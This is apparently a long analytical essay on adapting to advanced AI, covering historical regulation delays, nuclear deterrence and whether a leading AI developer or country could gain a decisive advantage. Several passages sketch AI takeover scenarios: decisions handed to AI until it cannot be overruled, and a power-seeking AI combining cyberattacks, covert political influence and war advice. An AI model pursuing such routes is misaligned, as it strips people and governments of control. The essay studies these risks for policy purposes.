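Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm (on purpose or by accident), a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Governments and companies can act before any of these steps, but only action before the third, fourth or fifth counts as adaptation.

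In one of the paper's examples, a small terrorist group uses an AI system to find flaws in the software that runs a city's power grid, and switches the grid off. Patients die in hospitals and businesses lose money. Before the attack, the developer could have trained its system to refuse such requests or kept it from the public. Suppose these measures failed, perhaps because somebody stole the system or a less careful developer built a similar one.

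That leaves avoidance, defence and remedy, as with the scam emails. To avoid attacks, governments can agree to track down and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, which makes attacking riskier, and can watch networks for intruders who have not yet acted.

For defence, the grid's operators can use AI themselves to find and repair the flaws before an attacker finds them, and they can warn other operators about them. If the power goes off anyway, remedies limit the damage. Hospitals can keep backup generators, engineers can practise restarting the grid, and the government can compensate the victims.

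A city that has all of these measures doesn't need any one of them to be very good. Suppose that avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence defeats four fifths of the rest, and backup power halves the damage from those that succeed. Of every hundred attacks that would have taken place, ten succeed, and they do as much damage as five would have done without backup power. But this arithmetic depends on the measures failing independently. If an attacker can also disable the generators, backup power no longer reduces the damage, and a very capable AI might help an attacker do that.

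To keep these measures up to date, society has to repeat three steps: identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they worked and what risk remains. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. The cycle can begin before anyone gets hurt. When their paper came out, DARPA and ARPA-H, two American research agencies, were already funding work to harden infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws.

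Bernardi and colleagues expect the most trouble at the third step. Smoking's dangers were widely understood for decades before governments did much about them. Officials may lack money, staff or authority, and some problems need several countries to act together. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that rapid change could create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of these may do permanent damage even if they go unchecked only briefly.

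Their framework is weakest on another of their examples, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand their decisions to AI until nobody can overrule it. One proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. But this only works if officials still have the power to remove the AI, and the harm in this example is that they have lost it.

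More recent work has tried to measure resilience, with some disagreement over terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "adaptation" for measures that make a society less vulnerable to future shocks, and uses "absorption" for those that keep essential services running during a shock, such as the hospital generators. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that the two can conflict, since people busy preserving a system may resist changing it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends that framework to cover what individual companies contribute to protecting society from AI systems that act on their own.

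These schemes are too new to have a record, so Bernardi and colleagues mostly use older technologies as evidence that adaptation works. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by Bernardi, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. It attributes the fall partly to speed limits and safety campaigns, and partly to seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, which look more like changes to the technology than adaptation to it.

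### Three histories

The first law is often useless, so how long adaptation has taken depends on which rule one counts. The three cases below are timed from the first serious evidence of harm, except nuclear weapons, which are timed from the year a second state had the bomb.

| Danger | Start | First rule | First rule with a clear effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in British textile mills | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 49 years |
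| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974 | 1978 | 1989 | 15 years |
| Nuclear tests and arsenals | 1949 | 1963 | 1963 for fallout, 1987 for arsenals | 14 and 38 years |

In 1784 a fever broke out at a cotton mill in Radcliffe, near Manchester. Magistrates asked local doctors to investigate, and the doctors reported that long hours and night work were bad for the children there. Parliament first responded in 1802 with a law that limited pauper apprentices to twelve hours of work a day but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and mill owners largely ignored it. An 1819 law banned children under nine from working in cotton mills, but it had no inspectors either.

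The 1833 act created four paid inspectors, who had the right to enter any of about 3,000 mills. Four were too few to watch every mill, and parents and owners lied about children's ages. But the inspectors wrote regular reports, and Parliament used their evidence in 1844 when it made owners fence off dangerous machines. Bernardi and colleagues describe this same cycle, which here took about a decade.

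The delay left children with crushed fingers, bent spines and shorter lives. Neither they nor most of their parents could vote, while many mill owners had influence in Parliament. Owners also argued that shorter hours would ruin them. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior claimed that a mill's whole profit came from the last hour of the working day. Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing.

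Governments responded faster to the threat to the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but few countries followed. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and it came into force in 1989. At first the protocol required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but they soon tightened it, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996.

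Several things made this problem easier to solve than most. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition in 1986, when it saw a market for substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Giving up CFCs also changed little for most people, who could buy similar refrigerators made without them.

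Most of the people harmed by those fifteen years lived elsewhere or had not yet been born. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and a United Nations assessment in 2022 did not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until about 2066. Until then, more people will get skin cancer than otherwise would have. People who cite the ozone layer as a success mean that the treaty got rid of a technology. Adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' narrow sense would have meant learning to live with less ozone. The American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested something like this in 1987, with hats, sunglasses and sun cream.

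Nuclear weapons are the hardest of the three to judge. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. By 1955, as Joy recounts, both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Scientists from both sides began meeting at the Pugwash conferences on arms control in 1957, about fifteen years too late in Joy's view.

In the first treaty, signed in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and underwater. An American test in 1954 had spread radioactive fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments. France and China kept testing in the air for years, but fallout dropped sharply. A 1972 agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads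 on each missile, so both sides added warheads. The world's arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they peaked at around 70,000 warheads. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles followed in 1987, and today there are about 12,000 warheads.

The early nuclear tests caused cancers and loss of land among Marshall Islanders, Kazakh villagers, Aboriginal Australians and Americans downwind of the Nevada test site. Hardly any of them had a say in the testing. Everyone else faced a risk of war, which is easy to forget because the war didn't happen.

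These rules can also lapse. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it, and New START, the last treaty that limited the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries also agreed to the rules when neither had won. The Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States in 1963, but enough to make a war unbearable, and by 1972 it had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Each side accepted limits partly because it could not protect itself from the other's weapons. If the United States, which developed the bomb first, had kept its lead, it would have had much less reason to agree.

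In all three cases, somebody could overrule or threaten the people who gained from the technology. Parliament could overrule mill owners, and governments could overrule DuPont. The harm also came in stages, so people could learn from the early harm. Neither condition is certain to hold for the next technology.

### The cases nobody is left to study

These histories may give us too much confidence that institutions, though slow, eventually adapt, because we can study only the dangers that left survivors. Joy quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined technology arising on many planets, where some civilisations set limits in time and others perish. Only the surviving civilisations would still have historians, who would all find that their own institutions had coped.

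A more ordinary bias comes from choosing famous successes. Someone trying to reassure people would not have picked climate change as the third history. The climate scientist James Hansen told the American Senate in 1988 that warming had begun, and the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions are now more than 50% higher than they were then.

Near misses suggest how differently nuclear history could have gone. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and according to a later government review, a single switch kept one of them from exploding. During the Cuban crisis American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system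 reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he wasn't sure. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by the British institute Chatham House, lists thirteen cases in which somebody nearly used nuclear weapons by mistake or in a crisis.

Not all of this was luck. Engineers had fitted the switch deliberately. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and ground radar did not confirm the five it reported. But no institution had arranged for Arkhipov to be on that submarine rather than another in the group.

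The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is some evidence for good institutions, but it is far from proof. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the world would have had about a 93% chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. At a terrifying 2% a year, it would still have had about a 21% chance. The absence of war should therefore multiply the odds we give the lower figure over the higher one by about four.

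The problem may be worse for dangers that would kill everyone. People cannot find such a disaster in their own past, however likely it was, so they may underestimate the risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Philosophers disagree about how much it should change anyone's estimate of the risk. It also applies only partly to nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would have left survivors, and some of them would have recorded how the institutions failed.

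The historical record is also biased in the other direction. When people prevent a disaster completely, the warning looks foolish afterwards. Programmers spent years repairing computers that could not handle dates after 1999, very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Brown and Duguid hoped that Joy would be proved wrong because people had listened to him. Histories probably leave out some early successes of adaptation because nothing happened that needed explaining.

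Even the ozone treaty, the best of the three cases, owed something to chance. The companies that based their refrigerants on chlorine didn't know the choice mattered, and the chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that they could have used bromine instead. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone dozens of times more effectively. If they had used it, he thought, a severe ozone hole would have opened worldwide and in every season during the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

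## How could the first developer gain a decisive advantage?

Mill owners and chemical companies gave way because somebody else was strong enough to overrule them. People who expect the first developer to dominate think that a new technology could quickly make its owner too strong to overrule. Drexler made an early version of this argument in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, writing that a state that built the first molecular assemblers could "rapidly create a decisive military force".

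He had three reasons. Assemblers could copy themselves, so they might become abundant within days. They could make familiar weapons out of much better materials. And a state could finish designing its new weapons before it had any assemblers, because assemblers would build with atoms, which engineers already understand well.

Drexler used the term "design-ahead" for designing things before the tools to build them exist. It removes a delay that usually gives rivals time to catch up. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but armies needed more than a decade of trial and error to learn how to fight with aeroplanes, and by then every great power had some. A state that had finished its weapon designs before the breakthrough could build an arsenal about as fast as its assemblers could work.

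He similarly argued that automated engineers would speed up design, and that AI systems that could build better AI systems would cause explosive growth in capability, with effects he thought were hard to predict. The statistician I. J. Good had described this feedback loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion."

### An hour's delay

In a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland worked out what Drexler's machines would mean for rival states. He supposed that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that speed, the number of machines doubles every fifteen minutes, so a state that starts an hour late will face sixteen times as many machines as it has. Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

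Such a lead wouldn't last, however, because both states would start to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours, and the late starter would then roughly catch up. The hour's head start would help only a state that attacked before this happened.

So Gubrud worried most about rivals of roughly equal strength. Strategists call an arms race unstable if surging ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis unstable if moving first does. Gubrud expected two rival states with assemblers to face both kinds of instability, because neither could safely give the other even a few hours' head start.

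He did not expect a single winner. He argued that reaching the technology a few years early would be very expensive, while countries that waited could get there soon afterwards for much less. A leader would have at most a few years to impose a world order that kept competitors from rising. He also doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal, or that a democracy would start an unprovoked war even against a big country that had lost its nuclear weapons.

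Gubrud thought that advanced AI could cause most of this trouble without assemblers. People limited past arms races because they got tired, made mistakes and sometimes refused to fight. If machines could run the mines, the factories and the army, the whole system could build more of itself, although factories would take far longer than fifteen minutes to double.

### Lead time and takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leading project's head start over the next one with the length of the takeoff, without assuming any particular weapon. Rival technology projects have usually been months or years apart. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will be partway through it together, and none is likely to be far enough ahead to dominate the others. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting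 months or years could produce either outcome.

If capability grows exponentially, doubling every d months, a project that is L months ahead has 2^(L/d) times the capability of its follower.

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Four-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

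With a yearly doubling, a four-month lead gives the leader about a quarter more capability, which a rival might make up for by spending more. With a monthly doubling, the same four months give it sixteen times as much. (Gubrud's hour is the same sum with a doubling time of fifteen minutes.)

In the formula, "capability" has to be something that can double, such as the number of AI researchers a project can run, but sixteen times as many researchers won't necessarily design weapons that are sixteen times as good. The formula also doesn't show whether the lead stays the same length while progress speeds up.

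Bostrom then asked whether the leader would use its advantage to form a singleton. Governments and companies might hold back because they dislike large risks, they gain less and less from each extra bit of power, they have moral and legal rules against some of the necessary acts, and their members may refuse to go along. In the discussion of this chapter that Grace hosted, a commenter called Larks illustrated the dislike of risk by supposing that the United States, when it alone had the atomic bomb, could have taken a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed. It would probably have declined, but an AI that cared only about the size of the prize might have accepted.

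Whoever is about to lose their lead also has a reason to act while they still have it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes this point and suggests that a superintelligence might allow a "bloodless regime change", which would remove one of the strongest reasons for restraint.

### Does gradual progress spread power?

Christiano thinks that big leads are unlikely if progress is gradual. Before anyone builds an AI that could overpower the world, somebody will have built a slightly weaker one, and before that a weaker one still. People will sell these systems and use them widely, so by the time the strongest one exists, the armies, companies and regulators it would have to overcome will already be using AI that is nearly as good.

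In the discussion Grace hosted, a commenter suggested that a small project might not need to outproduce everyone if it could steal or overcome a few important targets, such as armies. Christiano thought others would sooner confiscate such a project's assets, and replied that it would still have to grow enormously. A project with a $1 billion budget that became a thousand times as productive would produce about $1 trillion a year, less than the world then spent on its militaries. Even a ten-thousandfold increase would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output.

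Christiano allowed for one exception, in which the value of different resources changes abruptly. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became the main source of power, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90% of what mattered. If the change were slow, others would see it coming and invest too. Christiano also wasn't sure that progress would be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

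In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress was gradual. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times as fast, and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

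He argues that weapons have gone out of date quickly since industrialisation. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had steamships with iron hulls. He borrows the rating system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He concludes that, on several occasions, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress becomes ten to a hundred times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be enough.

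Kokotajlo's toy model shows how a project could get far ahead even if the rest of the world discovers more ideas in total. In the model, projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them, and each project can use all the public ideas and its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, so it discovers new ones fastest and adds them to its hoard.

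He thought that AI projects could keep such secrets for long enough. Spies and leakers would still be human, so they wouldn't work ten times as fast just because research did. Investors might also accept years of losses, as DeepMind's parent company was already doing, so the leader wouldn't have to sell its best ideas. Followers could pool their research and shut the leader out, but he expected this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few very able people talking face to face. If a coalition succeeded, it would itself be a project with a decisive advantage.

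Kokotajlo later added a note to the essay admitting that the original argument "made a big mistake". He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has hoarded 100 ideas and a follower would take a year to discover them, so the leader is a year ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the follower can discover them in about five weeks, and the leader needs a hoard of 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

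He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if each project relies only on its own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

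Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive lead is unlikely if many projects share in the progress, which is nearly the opposite of what he first argued. This may go slightly too far, because each month of lead is worth more when progress is faster. In the table above, a twelve-month lead with a yearly doubling gives the leader twice its follower's capability. If progress becomes twelve times as fast and the lead shrinks to one month, the leader still has twice the capability. Faster progress therefore gives the leader no extra advantage by itself. To get further ahead, the leader has to keep a large share of the progress to itself.

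Kokotajlo still thought that the leads in his essay would be long enough if somebody could keep them, and that a company doing about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had also shifted a little. He agreed that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. They mainly disagreed about companies. Kokotajlo thought a company might take over the American government from within, rather than fight the United States.

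### From capability to control

A developer sixteen times as capable as a rival would still have to turn its AI into weapons, money or influence to make the rival obey. Arguments about decisive advantage often leave out this step.

Pimpale defines the goal more precisely than world domination. An advantage is decisive if its holder could stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it kept advancing, and might plausibly be willing to do so. The willingness condition rules out some weapons for some actors. A terrorist group might use a disease that killed 99% of humanity, but no democracy would. Pimpale also expects a leader to take the first workable route, since rivals may catch up if it waits for a better one. The weapons are therefore likely to be ones people can already foresee, such as those that would otherwise arrive in the next twenty to fifty years.

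Whatever method the leader uses, its lead in AI must last longer than it takes to turn that lead into a decisive advantage. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and needs three years to build a new kind of army. Its rival will have equally good AI after four months, which leaves thirty-two months to copy the army, prepare a defence or sabotage the factories. Designing weapons in advance saves only the part of those three years that would have gone to design. An AI may design a drone in an afternoon, but people still have to obtain the metal, build the factory and find out why early drones fail.

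Cyberattacks need the least material, since an attacker can use computers it already has. They can also be very fast if the attacker is already inside the target's networks. But their effects tend to be temporary, because the victim repairs its systems and fixes the vulnerability. A leader could use them to set back a rival's AI project or cut a city's power for a while, but it couldn't use them to inspect a laboratory or govern a country. They would probably be most useful for gaining time to do something else.

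Conventional force can hold territory and keep other people's laboratories closed. It also takes the most material, including factories, energy, minerals and weapons, and the leader can hardly hide the preparations. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) recommend that the American military look for ways to use AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command (letting junior officers decide how to carry out their orders) and resilience against cyberattacks. These could matter a lot in a war, but a country with slightly worse AI could adopt most of them too. A conventional victory would be much easier if the leader's factories could double their own number every few months, as in the automated economy that Gubrud described.

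Covert political influence needs little material but probably a lot of time. A company or an AI system could advise officials, fund candidates, run campaigns and help its allies into important posts, but elections and appointments happen on human schedules, however fast the AI is. The effort would also have to stay secret, because opponents could investigate it or switch off the computers once they understood it. Pimpale expects covert capabilities to do more harm than public ones for a related reason. A state can threaten people with a public capability without ever using it, but a covert one is worthless once rivals know about it, so its owner can benefit only by using it.

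An AI that wanted power might combine several of these methods. In a later comment in the discussion Grace hosted, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a third world war between groups of humans, in which the AI advised one side and ended up in charge. Economic power could also help by buying weapons and friends, but that takes time too.

### Would nuclear weapons stop the leader?

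Nuclear weapons make it much harder to turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, because a country that is losing a conventional war can still destroy its enemy's cities. This threat depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The first developer would have to remove that ability by destroying nearly all of its rival's weapons at once, stopping the order to launch them, or shooting down the missiles.

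Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think AI probably won't give its first developer a decisive advantage. In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they argued that as long as deterrence holds, the winner of a dispute between nuclear powers is often the side that cares more and will run greater risks, rather than the stronger side. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on something Russia cares about enough.

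Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar is of little use underwater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI might narrow the search considerably by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses just one could still lose its cities.

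China and Russia also put missiles on large trucks and keep moving them. Image recognition is a good way to look for the trucks, but the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive faster. These countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

Missile defence has similar problems. American officials have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences.

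Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure about cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and would survive a direct hit, but hackers don't need to reach them physically. Even so, cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for their commanders to open if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

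An attacker would have to do all this at once, without having rehearsed it on the real targets. Lalwani imagines somebody telling an American president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would believe it. Most presidents would probably want better evidence before ordering an attack that could lead to the loss of several cities if the system were wrong.

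Both guests admit that a fast takeoff could change their answer. They also mention that from about the 1960s to the 1980s the American navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly realise, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. This advantage never made a disarming strike possible, but followers evidently don't always respond in time.

By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that a large AI lead could lower the cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a country can always add missiles more cheaply than its enemy can stop them. If AI did most of the design and paperwork, the leader's interceptors might cost $100,000 each. The follower's missiles would still cost $1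 million, so building more of them would no longer help.

The leader could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites could look for the surface wakes of moving submarines, and underwater drones could follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors could wait in orbit for any missiles that survived the first attack. More accurate warheads could be much smaller, which Pimpale thinks might reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands. He fears that a government might accept that many deaths.

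Pimpale's figures don't fully support this conclusion. He predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would reduce the price of the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. The interceptor would have to become a hundred times cheaper to cost $100,000. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where manufacturing and launches make up between 31% and 51% of spending and the rest is mostly research and office work. If AI did all the rest for free, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. Pimpale expects manufacturing to become cheaper too, since it includes engineers' time and overpriced parts, but it would have to become much cheaper for even a tenfold saving. If the interceptor and the missile cost the same, a follower with a much smaller budget could still be at a disadvantage.

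Gubrud anticipated much of this dispute in 1997. He thought a state with advanced nanotechnology could dig shelters for its whole population, build interceptors in almost any number and send insect-sized machines to disable its enemy's weapons. But he pointed out that these scenarios assume the follower does nothing. Even with ordinary technology, he wrote, a large nuclear power that saw the danger could increase its arsenal to tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade.

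Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly assume that the follower can respond, while Pimpale's argument requires the leader to stay far ahead long enough to build and launch this equipment. Other countries would see the satellites going up. They could add weapons, sabotage the leader's AI projects or ask for a treaty, although Pimpale notes that the leader would have little reason to sign one. Deterrence would therefore probably survive a lead of a few months, but it is less likely to survive a lead of many years, or a takeoff so fast that AI also removes most of the delay in building things.

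Some strategists have started planning for the possibility that a rival will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work). Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND, propose that the United States prepare to "ride out" its arrival, drawing on what made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They suggest making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. If the strategy works, a country could remain safe even if a rival develops the technology first.

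Nuclear deterrence also protects fewer people than the argument about great powers suggests. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a leader that could not disarm Russia or China might still dominate many countries that have neither a bomb nor an ally willing to use one for them. Deterrence depends on an opponent that fears losing its cities. An AI system might care only about its own computers, and threats against those would work only if others knew where they all were.

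Nuclear deterrence protects least against a takeover from within, because a country can't threaten its own capital with its own missiles. Anyone who captured the government of a nuclear power would still face the other nuclear powers, but would also control that country's arsenal, so foreign states would be very cautious about trying to remove them.

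## Could an early economic lead become permanent?

A country that could not disarm its rivals might still outgrow them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a country that came to produce nearly everything could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and he says his conclusions are tentative.

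### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every thirty years. When two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. The American economy is about eight times as big as the British one, and it would still be eight times as big after a century if both grew at 2% a year.

Davidson thinks that AI could change this. A country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers today. If AI and robots could do all the work that people do, it could spend its output on more of them, they would produce more output, and it could spend that on still more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. (He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.) He illustrates the idea with this equation:

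Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets the strength of the feedback. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy eight times as big grows eight times as fast. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 8 and 1. The leader initially grows at 8% a year and the follower at 1%.

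| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 1.05 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.11 | 36 |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 |

The equation can't hold indefinitely, because it would make the leader's output infinite after twelve and a half years. Shortages of energy or materials, or the limits of technology, would slow growth before then. But Davidson's argument only requires growth to be very fast for a while. He estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with most of the world's output, and he thinks the best possible technology might allow it to double in weeks.

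In this example, the follower takes 87.5 years to reach an output of 8 and stays 87.5 years behind from then on, however large the ratio gets. If the leader's growth hits a ceiling, the follower will reach the same ceiling 87.5 years later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those years to shut the follower out.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

The two countries in the example grow in isolation, but real countries trade, so a group of small economies can grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

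He thinks the United States could pass that threshold if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The US share is 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but it would reach 73% if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's.) China might also pass the threshold if it took the lead. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

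Having slightly more than half would be only a small advantage, though. Suppose one bloc has 51% of world output and is growing at 3% a year, the other has 49%, and both follow Davidson's equation. The larger bloc is only about sixteen months ahead. Its economy becomes ten times as big as the other's only when its output is doubling in about a month. If anything slows growth before that point, the two blocs will stay much closer together.

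A leader that stopped trading would also lose goods that it can't make. For example, the most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an American competitor would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had 60% of world output would still have 60%, so it could credibly threaten to stop trading and then negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. If economies were doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon make up the lost output.

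This works only if the break hurts everyone about equally. If output fell to a third of its previous level in the leading country but only to half elsewhere, the leader's 60% share would drop to 50% and it would lose its majority. A country that led in AI but bought its chipmaking machines abroad could easily lose more than the others.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his own argument. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to invent, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI has already spread this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems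 much easier to build. Foreign customers could also buy a new robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling things that foreigners want. Davidson expects strong commercial pressure against such restrictions, because AI would be most useful in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might show German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms could keep most of the profit. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

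He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. Many Americans would object to cutting off other democracies, especially if it made the United States poorer too. He thinks such an effort is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try it, using obedient AI systems to control the economy.

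Kokotajlo disagreed with him about diffusion in an online discussion of the essay. He extended his earlier point about human spies to human engineers, who would take as long as ever to copy a product even if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast. If foreign engineers needed a year to take a product apart and build their own version, the leader would make a century's worth of ordinary progress in that time. Spies and leakers would also have less to pass on once AI systems did the research and hardly any human knew the details. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth about fifty years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo thought such a lead might let even a fairly small country outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

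Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI as well, perhaps bought from the leader's own companies. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would keep its best systems for itself, and that systems six months out of date would be far slower at the job. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow, but said that rapid progress in software could end before robots had rebuilt the physical economy. Followers would then get equally good AI with years of construction still to come. Kokotajlo expected the two stages to overlap, with the leader already owning more than half of the useful factories and machines when others caught up in software. How much they would overlap depends on how quickly robots can build more robots, and nobody has good evidence about that.

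Kokotajlo's correction to his 2019 essay applies here too, so his argument works only if the leader keeps its best AI to itself. Davidson thinks that would take a deliberate effort.

Davidson also considers whether people would refuse to start such a process because it could later be turned against them. Suppose a hundred people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks this risk wouldn't deter a single country, whose government can prevent it from splitting, or an alliance united by an ideology such as democracy. The alliance seems more vulnerable than he suggests, since the member with the best AI might soon produce more than half of the alliance's output by itself.

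### Space, and a single company

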